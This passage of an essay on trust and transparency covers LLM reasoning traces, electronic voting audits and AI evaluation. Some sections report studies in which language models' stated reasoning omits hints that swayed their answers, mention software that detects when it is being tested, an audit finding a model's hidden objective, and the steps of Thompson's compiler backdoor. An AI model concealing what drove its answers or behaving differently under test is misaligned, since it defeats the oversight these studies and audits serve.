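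This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that users need explanations. An accurate explanation can justify someone's belief that a system works, and so can a good test record. Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that their link between explanations and trustworthiness is a theoretical claim, not an experimental finding. The link also depends on the explanation being accurate, and inaccurate explanations are a particular problem with language models.

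### Showing users a language model's reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, and companies often show users the trace or a summary of it. These models appear to answer "how" questions about themselves, as Pieters wanted.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether LLM explanations help people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates and gave each person eight problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

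| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Answer and a case for it | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Answer and a case for and against it | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the traces accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who read the case for and against. Only readers of the one-sided case accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the case for and against improves their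 judgement.

Even these differences are uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points. The two-sided case did better than the bare answer by about that much. The two-sided case is still promising because it shows users how an answer might be wrong, and the note about the unusual apartment helped people in a similar way.

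In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied a model's explanations of its answers to general knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, the explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

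How a text presents added detail also affects whether the detail helps. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 participants the same problems solved in six formats and planted a single error in some of the solutions. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the errors and reported an error in 7.7% of the sound solutions. With a format that set out a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and reported an error in 19.2% of the sound solutions, although this format was the most popular overall.

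So users' preferences seem to be a poor guide to which explanation will help them. The percentages are imprecise, because each participant checked only one problem in each format, so there were at most 50 judgements per format. The formats differed in wording and structure as well as length. The result supports Pieters's general warning that an elaborate explanation can do worse than a simple one, but it doesn't confirm his single scale from too little detail to too much.

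Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in a model's reasoning in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short scenario, a model's moral verdict on it and the model's reasoning. The researchers had removed an important step from some of the arguments and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
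|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People who reported an error tended to trust the model less (a correlation of −0.45), as one would expect if they were weighing what they read. But trust correlated much more strongly with agreeing with the verdict (0.82). A confident tone made people less likely to notice errors but hardly affected how much they said they trusted the model. No group saw a verdict without reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether showing the reasoning raised or lowered trust. It does show that many people miss the flaw in an argument, even when they are asked right after reading it whether there is one.

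### Whether a displayed explanation opens anything

The formula in the apartment experiments was the model's actual computation, and anyone with a calculator could have repeated it. A reasoning trace, by contrast, is text that a language model produces. The model generates each word, or part of a word, through a calculation with billions of numbers, and that calculation is the inside of the black box. The trace then becomes input for the text that follows, so it can influence the answer, but it doesn't record how the model arrived at each word.

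Unlike a reasoning trace, an explanation written after the answer can't have played any part in producing it. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek R1 answered the exam questions and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the case for each answer. Participants found V3's case helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, but R1's own trace only 56.5% of the time. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance? (2025)* similarly found, with 100 users, that people understood raw traces less well than summaries or explanations written afterwards. People's sense that an explanation shows how an AI reached its answer is therefore weak evidence that it does.

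Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. They ask a question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its stated reasoning mentions the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say (2026)* applied this test to models that write out their reasoning before the answer, and sorted 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the model:

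| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of these cases, compared with about one in eight for someone who also read the reasoning. *Lie to Me (2026)* found a similar difference, with the hint appearing in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers.

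Both counts come from keyword searches, which are crude because a model's reasoning can mention a hint without stating that the model followed it. Estimates of faithfulness also depend on the method used to judge the reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, one automated method classified 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another classified 82.6%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? (2025)* disputes what the test shows, arguing that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. A doctor who explains a diagnosis by the patient's symptoms, without mentioning that a colleague suggested it, gives an incomplete account but not necessarily a false one. The paper's experiments used fairly small models, so the results may not apply to the larger ones that most people use.

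For someone deciding whether to rely on a system, though, an incomplete explanation can be nearly as bad as a false one. She would want to know that a stray remark can change the answer, because that is one way the system can fail. She is also unlikely to notice the omission, since Park and colleagues' participants overlooked missing steps more often than any other flaw.

A reasoning trace therefore seems to make a language model slightly less opaque. The user can learn some things from it that the answer leaves out, but not how the model computed the trace or the answer. This makes it hard to apply Pieters's advice that an explanation should have the right goal and the right amount of detail. The full trace probably reveals more of what influenced the answer, but users find it hard to follow. A summary is easier to read but may leave out the one sentence that mattered.

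### Why ratings do not separate confidence from trust

Most of these experiments measure trust by asking people for a rating or recording whether they accept the system's advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context (2026)* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. It adds that records of conversations with an AI show what users say next, but mostly not what they believe or later decide.

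People's stated trust in a model and their reliance on it don't always change together. *PaperTrail (2026)* describes an interface for asking a language model about research literature and comparing its claims with the evidence for them. The 26 participants said they trusted the model less when they used the interface, but their reliance on the model didn't change significantly. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were somewhat more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but they followed both equally.

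Neither measure would identify trust in Luhmann's sense, even if the two always agreed. Suppose two people use a program that summarizes contracts, and both rate their trust at 6 out of 7 and accept the same summary. One has confidence, because they have never imagined that the program could miss a clause. The other has trust, because they know that it sometimes does, have considered paying a lawyer and have decided that the program is good enough for a small contract. Peters and Visser warn that experimenters can easily mistake confidence for trust.

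Two studies of a different kind come closer to distinguishing trust from confidence. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, asked more than 450 people to choose between pairs of systems, such as a restaurant recommender and an investment adviser, and to explain their choices. The participants had an alternative, but the systems were fictional and nothing was at stake for them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations (2025)* collected the experiences of 192 users in the German-speaking world who had encountered false output from language models. They often checked answers that mattered to them and usually accepted answers to everyday questions. So the same person may trust a language model with an important question and merely have confidence in it with a trivial one.

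To test Pieters's prediction about failure, a study would have to offer an alternative, explain the risks beforehand and record how people respond when the system fails. The table shows how fully five of the studies meet these conditions.

| Study | Alternative | Risks explained beforehand | Response after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilcec | None offered | No | Ratings after a disappointing grade |
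| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | The participant's own estimate | Only implicitly, in the visible formula | Not a main measure |
| Palod and colleagues | Rejecting the answer | Only in the case for and against | Not measured |
| Inie | Another fictional system | No | Not measured |
| *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* | Whatever users had in daily life | Not controlled | Users' own accounts |

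### A study that could tell them apart

A better test would need all three conditions at once. Suppose people earn money by checking invoices for errors over four weeks, and an AI program does most of the work. Half of the participants can choose between the program and a human checking service at the same price. The other half are given the program and not told about any alternative.

Each half then splits into three groups. The first reads that the program did well in tests. The second reads a list of the program's known weaknesses, such as overlooking duplicate invoices with different dates, but learns nothing about how it works. The third reads how the program compares invoices and why this leads to the same weaknesses. If the second and third groups later behave alike, people need to know the risks but don't need to know how the program works.

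After two weeks, the program makes an expensive mistake, which is one of the listed weaknesses for half of each group and something nobody had mentioned for the other half. The researchers then offer everyone the human service for a small fee. They record who switches, who later returns to the program, how carefully the others check its work from then on, and whom they blame.

Pieters's account predicts that people who had a choice and knew how the program worked would stay with it more often than people who had only read about the tests. The difference should be much smaller when nobody had disclosed the weakness. If Luhmann's examples are the better guide, people who had a choice and read only the list should stay just as often as those who knew how the program worked.

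Asking someone whether she has considered that the program might fail makes her consider it, so researchers would have to wait until after the mistake to ask. Until then, they would have to rely on signs such as whether she had looked up other services. People who choose the program may also like it more to begin with. A small discount could persuade nearly everyone to choose it, which would keep the groups comparable.

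Staying with the program shouldn't automatically count as a success. Some participants should receive a version so unreliable that they would do better to leave, and a good explanation would help them see that and leave. Otherwise, explanations that make people stubborn would score well. The researchers should also repay any money participants lose because of the planned mistake.

The groups would have to be larger than in most of the experiments so far. Suppose 60% of the people who had only read about the tests would switch after the mistake, compared with 45% of those who understood the program. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

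n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

people. With two levels of choice, three explanations and two kinds of mistake there are 12 groups, or about 2,000 participants, before adding any for the unreliable version. Palod and colleagues had 25 people per group and Kizilcec had 30 to 39, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 3,800 people in all, so a study of this size is feasible.

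## How a system is designed so that it can be opened

Researchers can explain an invoice program to people only if somebody knows how it works, and that depends largely on how its designers built it. Pieters called for design for transparency. He observed that companies usually treat explaining their security as a business strategy for dealing with questions, not as part of the design. He suggested that designers could work out explanation trees while building a system, but left the details to later research. Meanwhile, election researchers had begun to develop a different idea, a voting system whose results people can check without knowing anything about the inside of the machine.

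### How far down the opening has to go

Suppose Nedap had published its source code in the 1990s. A programmer could have read all of it, found nothing wrong and still have been deceived, because a processor does not run source code. Another program, the compiler, first translates it into instructions for the processor. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how an attacker can use that translation. He had helped to create the Unix operating system, and his example was the program that checks Unix users' passwords. The attack has three steps:

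1. He changed the compiler so that whenever it translated the password program, the result also accepted an extra password of his own. The source code of the password program stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the change.
2. A compiler is itself a program, and an older copy of the compiler translates it. So he added a second change, which put both changes into every new copy of the compiler.
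3. He translated this version once, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source code.

After that, the source code of both programs was clean, but the attack survived in every new copy of the compiler.

A program can contain something that its source code lacks, as Thompson showed with a harmless example. A programmer who wants a compiler to recognize a new symbol for the vertical tab must first write in the compiler's source code that the symbol stands for character number 11. Once that version of the compiler is installed, she can replace the number in the source code with the symbol itself, because the installed compiler already translates the symbol into 11. The number is then only in the translated program.

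Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He could have hidden the attack in other programs that process code, or in the microcode inside the processor, and he thought attacks would be harder to detect at lower levels. So someone who opens the voting program still depends on the compiler and, even after opening that too, on the processor.

In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), David A. Wheeler proposed a partial remedy, which is to translate the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final program should match it bit for bit. To escape this test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in the same way. This makes the attack much harder, but the test doesn't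 check the processor.

Even if the compiler is trustworthy, the machines in the polling station may be running a different program. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Declaration of Software Independence* that after someone proves a program correct, officials still have to ensure that every machine runs that version throughout the voting period.

A corrupted compiler changes what a program does even when experts have examined the program, and an attacker who knows which parts they will read can put the attack somewhere else. This makes Pieters's position harder to defend. He accepted that opening a system reveals only some of its risks, which suggests that users can still trust the parts experts have examined.

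### Checking the result instead of the machine

The answer for elections was to stop relying on the software to be correct. In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) called a voting system software-independent if a hidden fault in its software, or hidden tampering with it, cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

According to Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, a voting system depends on its software if an attacker could secretly replace any of it and then change who wins without fear of detection. The Dutch Nedap machine fails this test because it kept no record outside its own memory. A system in which voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them passes because people can count the paper again.

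Rivest sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". He also defines a stronger version, in which officials can correct a wrong outcome without holding the election again. A system that could only detect an error would leave a country with a void election. Scanned paper ballots make correction possible if someone has kept them safe.

Testing machines on election day is a poor substitute. Officials can set aside a few machines and feed them artificial votes, but Rivest notes that corrupt software might receive a signal indicating whether the election is real. Volkswagen's software later used the position of the steering wheel in a similar way to detect tests. For a system that depends on its software, he thought certification should require a formal proof of correctness, published source code, and proof that the machine runs the approved version. He said voting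 systems at the time could not provide that last proof.

The United States included software independence in version 2.0 of its voluntary guidelines for voting systems in February 2021. But Jamroga and colleagues found that the original definition, taken literally, would accept a system that declares every result wrong, since such a system never misses an error. Their version defines software independence relative to a particular set of legal and practical audits, and it allows an audit to raise an alarm only if something has changed the outcome. The same machine might therefore be software-independent in a country that allows recounts but not in one that forbids them.

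A voting system can be verifiable without the election being verified. Paper ballots stored in a warehouse make an election verifiable even if nobody counts them, and Rivest would still call the system software-independent. Jamroga and colleagues conclude that using such a system does not by itself give the public adequate reason to trust the outcome. Somebody has to do the checks and act on the results, and errors can come from outside the software, such as from an unguarded ballot box.

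Voters are a weak point too. Some machines let voters choose on a screen and then print a ballot for them to read. Rivest counts these as software-independent because he assumes that enough voters will notice a wrong printout, and he suggests more voter education if they don't. But Jamroga and colleagues cite considerable evidence that voters rarely check printouts and are unlikely to notice changes. The ballot printer that the second Dutch commission proposed would have had this weakness even if engineers had solved the problem with its radio signals. Hand-marked ballots avoid it because voters mark their choices on the paper themselves, without software.

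### An audit of a 60% winner

Recounting every paper ballot is slow, so statisticians developed a way to check the winner from a sample. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) defines a risk-limiting audit as a procedure with a known maximum chance, called the risk limit, of letting a wrong outcome stand. "Outcome" means who won, since an exactly correct count is practically impossible.

Suppose a machine reports that Anna beat Bram by 60% to 40%, and the law sets a risk limit of 5%. Auditors draw ballots at random and read them by eye. In the simplest method, called BRAVO, they keep a running score that starts at 1 and compares the possibility that the reported result is right with the possibility that the election was a tie.

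- A ballot for Anna is more likely if the report is right, by a factor of 0.60 / 0.50, so the auditors multiply the score by 1.2.
- A ballot for Bram is less likely if the report is right, by a factor of 0.40 / 0.50, so they multiply the score by 0.8.

They stop and confirm Anna's victory when the score reaches 1 / 0.05 = 20. If it never reaches 20, they eventually count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine's result.

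The number 20 comes from treating the score as a gambler's money. If the election was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the money by 1.2 or by 0.8. The average factor is (1.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts with 1 euro and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros. If Bram really won, the bets are worse than fair and the gambler's chance is even smaller. So a false report has at most a 5% chance of passing the audit, whatever made it false, and the auditors don't need to know anything about the machine.

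If the report is right, the auditors can expect to finish fairly quickly. Seventeen ballots in a row for Anna would be enough, because 1.2¹⁷ is about 22. More typically, 60% of the sampled ballots will be for her. The logarithm of the score then grows on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per ballot. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 150 ballots. A sample with 90 votes for Anna and 60 for Bram would bring the score to 20.5. The slightly more exact formula in Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, gives 153.

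With more than two candidates, the auditors keep a separate score for each pair of a winner and a loser. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) gives an example in which three candidates received 50%, 30% and 20% of the vote. At the same risk limit, the auditors would need to check at least 14 ballots, and 123 on average.

The size of the sample depends on the winner's lead and hardly at all on the number of voters. Rivest (2015), in *DiffSum*, gives a short estimate for BRAVO, 2 ln(1/α) / m², where α is the risk limit and m is the lead as a fraction of the votes. For a risk limit of 5%, this gives:

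| Reported result | Lead | Ballots the auditors can expect to read |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 20 points | 150 |
| 55–45 | 10 points | 600 |
| 52–48 | 4 points | 3,700 |
| 51–49 | 2 points | 15,000 |

Auditors could confirm a clear national result with a few hundred ballots, but in a close contest in a small town they might as well count every ballot. Rivest suggests switching to a full hand count once the sample reaches about 4% of the ballots.

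BRAVO can also waste effort when the machine reports the right winner but the wrong percentages. If Anna's true share was 55% instead of the reported 60%, the logarithm of the score grows by almost exactly zero on average, so the score reaches 20 only through lucky runs of ballots for her. That may take a few hundred ballots or an enormous sample, even though she won comfortably. Stark designed ALPHA to avoid this by adjusting the expected share to the ballots the auditors have already seen.

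The guarantee also depends on the paper ballots. If someone has swapped them, the auditors will confirm the result that the substituted ballots give. Stark therefore requires a separate check, before the audit, of whether the ballots are complete and whether officials have kept them secure. When he wrote, fifteen US states authorized or required risk-limiting audits.

### What voters can check for themselves

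An audit depends on officials to guard the ballots, and an internet election has no paper ballots. End-to-end verification tries to let voters and outsiders track the votes for themselves. *End-to-end verifiability* (2015) begins with the simplest version, a public list of every voter's name and vote. Each voter could check her own line, and anyone could add up the total, but everybody would know how everybody voted. Most of the technical difficulty comes from allowing these checks while keeping votes secret.

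The usual solution is for the system to encrypt each vote and publish the encrypted votes on a public "bulletin board". The voter gets a receipt that doesn't show whom she chose. The checks then cover three links in a chain:

- Cast as intended: the encrypted vote contains the choice that the voter made.
- Recorded as cast: the same encrypted vote appears on the bulletin board.
- Tallied as recorded: the announced total follows from the encrypted votes on the board.

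For the last link, the system publishes a mathematical proof that anyone with the right software can check. Swiss Post's first system had a proof of this kind, and the flaw in it shows that somebody also has to check the verification method.

The first link is the hardest, because a voter can't see what an encrypted vote contains. Many systems use a method named after the cryptographer Josh Benaloh. The machine commits to an encrypted vote, and the voter then decides whether to cast it or challenge it. If she challenges it, the machine has to reveal how it encrypted the vote, and she can check whether it contains her choice. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) explains that this spoils the ballot, so she has to vote again. The method works because the machine can't predict which votes people will challenge. If voters challenged half of them at random, a machine that altered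 ten votes would go undetected only about once in a thousand times.

Victoria, Australia, used end-to-end verification in a state election. According to *Secure and Verifiable Electronic Voting in Practice* (2015), voters could compare their receipt with a printed list of candidates and later look up the receipt on the bulletin board. The system could show that their votes had reached the paper count, which officials carried out in the usual way. Some checks worked only if voters performed them.

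*Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) lists among its requirements that "enough" voters check their votes. In Estonia, only about 4% do, but even that rate can still expose tampering. If an attacker alters 100 votes at random and each voter has a 4% chance of checking hers, the probability that nobody notices is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. With ten altered votes it would be 66%, but ten votes rarely decide a national election.

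The calculation assumes that the attacker can't guess who will check, which seems optimistic. Voters who check are probably not a random group, and she could target people who seem unlikely to check. The calculation also assumes that someone acts on what voters find. With 100 altered votes, about four people would complain, and an official might well decide that they had forgotten what they pressed. Rivest accepts that a voter may detect a fault without having tangible proof of it. Jamroga and colleagues add that such checks give the public no evidence unless the public also learns how many voters checked, how well they checked and what happened to the errors they found.

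Everyone also depends on the bulletin board. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) requires that anyone can read the board, nobcan remove a vote from it, all observers see the same contents and it stays available. The paper also notes that security definitions typically assume an honest board. So a voter who finds her vote on the board still has to believe that other people see the same board.

Key-holders can fail as well. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the people who invent such systems, elected its officers with Helios, an end-to-end verifiable voting system. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to nullify the election, according to Schneier on Security's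 *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in its announcement, which is reproduced in a mailing-list post titled *When your security is too secure*.

No software had failed. The encrypted votes still existed, but nobody could decrypt them, much as in Basel-Stadt a few months later. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the association decided to require only two of the three parts of the key in future. If each trustee has, say, a 2% chance of losing a part, this reduces the chance of losing the election from about 5.9% to 0.12%. But it also means that two dishonest trustees, rather than three, are enough to read people's votes.

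### Whether a checked result deserves the name of trust

A supporter of Bram watches the auditors draw 150 ballots and sees the score pass 20. She no longer has confidence in Luhmann's sense, because she has considered that the count might have been wrong. She doesn't have trust in his sense either, because she never chose this way of voting and can't decline the result. She has seen good evidence that Anna won. Seligman would call her attitude confidence, but it doesn't clearly fit either of Luhmann's terms.

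Pieters subtitled his chapter on verifiable voting "Between Confidence and Trust", and *Verifiability of Electronic Voting* treats ways of checking a vote as a response to the demand for trustworthy systems. That seems right for the authorities. A council that can choose between scanners and hand counting knows how a scanner may fail and has an audit that will probably catch a failure that matters. It can therefore trust the scanner in Luhmann's sense even if the manufacturer never shows anyone the code. This is an exception to Pieters's claim if the black box is the scanner, but less of one if the box is Latour's, because the audit works only when people can see how officials store the ballots and draw the sample.

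Most voters will never watch an audit and will only hear that it took place, so they still have confidence rather than trust. But if an audit fails, a full hand count follows, and newspapers will report it. The public's confidence then depends on what the auditors found. Pieters wanted this connection between experts and the public, and TNO's unpublished reports did not provide it.

The number of people who can follow the check matters. Few citizens can evaluate a cryptographic proof, so most end-to-end schemes would have trouble meeting the German court's standard. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* responds with an end-to-end scheme that uses no cryptography. For audits, Rivest's DiffSum replaces the running score with a rule that needs only a pocket calculator. In an election with 50,000 votes and a risk limit of 10%, the auditors stop when the square of the winner's lead in the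 sample is more than seven times the number of votes sampled. The rule is easier to explain than BRAVO, but its error rates come from simulations, not a proof.

### AI models that people can read

The same approach works for some uses of AI. A company can check an invoice program's sums without knowing how the program found them. But a court that uses a program to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend has no comparable check. If the court keeps him in prison, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right.

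In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin compared two ways of predicting whether a person will be arrested. One was COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula, which American courts were using. The other was a short list of rules that another program had learned from data. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

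A defendant can apply the rules himself and notice if the court has his age wrong. He can also see that the rules treat young men differently from young women, and his lawyer can object to that. Rudin thought that explaining a black box afterwards was a poor alternative. A simpler explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, but one that doesn't is sometimes wrong, and the user can't tell when. She also rejected the common belief that more accurate models must be harder to understand, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and earlier offences.

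A readable model satisfies Pieters's demand that people can open the system when they want to, since only the data and the computer it runs on remain to be opened. It doesn't guarantee that people will read it carefully, as the apartment experiments showed.

Nobody has found a short list of rules that can do what a large language model does, so researchers have tried to understand models after they are trained. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps that led a model to particular answers. When they asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found an intermediate step that represented Texas before the answer "Austin". They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what happened inside the model.

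Gao and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to Rudin's idea in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). They trained small language models with nearly all the connections set to zero, so each part could directly influence only a few others. They could then isolate the few parts that did a simple job, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Such a model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one of the same ability, so building large models this way would be extremely expensive. Neither line of work has produced a readable version of a model that millions of people use.

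Developers can build in other kinds of openness much more easily. They can keep the training data, record which version of a model gave which answer, and save earlier versions for comparison. Like paper ballots, these records have to exist before anyone has a reason to check them. In Anthropic's auditing experiment, the teams that found the hidden objective had access to the training data as well as the model.

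### What European law will require

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as programs that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them to be transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the measures that allow people to oversee it.

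The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

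Article 13 doesn't require providers to publish source code or to use a model that people can read. A provider could probably comply with a closed model and thorough instructions, much of which would be, in Pieters's terms, an explanation from outside. But the instructions have to describe how the system may fail, so a hospital or employer that reads them can weigh the risks and decide not to buy. Job applicants don't receive these instructions. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision about them, but only after the decision.

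### Evaluators inside AI companies

The provider writes the instructions, so a buyer also needs a way to check whether they are true. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper and colleagues, argued that outside evaluators should be able to do more than send a model questions. With access to its internals, they can search much more efficiently for inputs that make it misbehave, and they can retrain it to see which abilities its training suppressed rather than removed. The paper also called for evaluators to see documents, training methods and the company's own test results. To protect the model, a company could let them work on its premises or through a restricted connection.

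In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, both companies and four others signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and an external auditor.

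In early October these promises were only a few weeks old, so there was hardly any practice to judge them by. Their value will depend on what "embedded" evaluators can see and whether they can publish their findings without the company's permission. An evaluator who works inside a company might see a model's internals and learn of the incidents that staff discuss, or she might have only the access of a paying customer. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the company can also end it when she becomes inconvenient.

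### Who gets access, and what they can do with it

Volkamer, Spycher and Dubuis give one of the more practical accounts of what to publish in *Measures to Establish Trust in Internet Voting*. They recommend full technical documentation for experts and a simplified version for everyone else, which should also state the limits of the system's security. Independent experts should confirm that the simplified version follows from the full one and omits none of those limits. Publishing two versions addresses a problem in Pieters's scale of detail, where the amount that suits an expert is useless to a voter. Volkamer and colleagues also want a public place where voters can ask questions, and they want everything published early enough to be read before the election.

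At one time, Estonia let people inspect the source code of its voting system only after signing a restrictive confidentiality agreement. Reviewers had to visit an office and could not use their own equipment. An expert might have learned a good deal there, but she could have told voters very little. Such access helps the system's owner find mistakes, but it helps the public only if the expert may at least say whether she would use the system.

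Designers should decide what people can inspect based on how the system might fail. For a voting machine, that includes how the ballots and keys are stored, as well as the code. For a language model, the training data and the record of past incidents may be more informative than billions of weights that nobody can interpret. An evaluator who can see only what the company chooses to show her is in much the same position as a user who reads only the advertising.

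Access is also more useful if a bad finding has consequences. In a risk-limiting audit, auditors must keep counting ballots until the evidence is strong enough or they have counted them all. Continuing the count therefore doesn't depend on an official's courage. An evaluator who discovers a dangerous ability in a model, but can't delay its release or warn anyone outside, can only advise the company. The power to act on her finding could also belong to a regulator or a hospital's purchasing committee, provided they hear from her before they decide.

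This kind of openness costs money. Volkamer and colleagues expect vendors to charge more if they must reveal their technology, and authorities need staff to write documents and answer questions. Audits can also become far larger than the theory requires. In Georgia's 2022 audit, people tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) calculates that a more efficient method would have needed about 1,300.

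Secrecy is sometimes worth protecting too. Voters have a right to it, and training data may contain private information about people who never agreed to have it inspected. The case for protecting a vendor's trade secrets is weaker, though a company that loses them may stop making voting machines. Volkamer and colleagues also mention that publication may expose embarrassing faults, and that people may lose their "blind trust" just because experts discuss security in public. They think authorities can gain credibility by fixing the faults and explaining how.

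Anderson's model suggested that under ideal conditions publication helps attackers and defenders equally. But someone who downloads a voting system's code only learns how the system works and doesn't gain control of the election, whereas someone who copies a language model's internals has the model itself and can retrain it to ignore its safeguards. The case for restricting access to powerful AI models is therefore stronger than the case was for keeping the Nedap machine secret. Restricted access leaves the public dependent on a few inspectors, which makes their independence and freedom to speak more important.

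A vendor has to pay part of the cost of making a system open to inspection before anyone can say whether it will be useful, and a vendor under pressure will be tempted to skip it. That omission can't always be fixed later. If the Dutch parliament had wanted to re-examine the elections of the 1990s, it could have ordered an inquiry and read the source code, but it could not have audited the results, because the voting machines left no paper to count.
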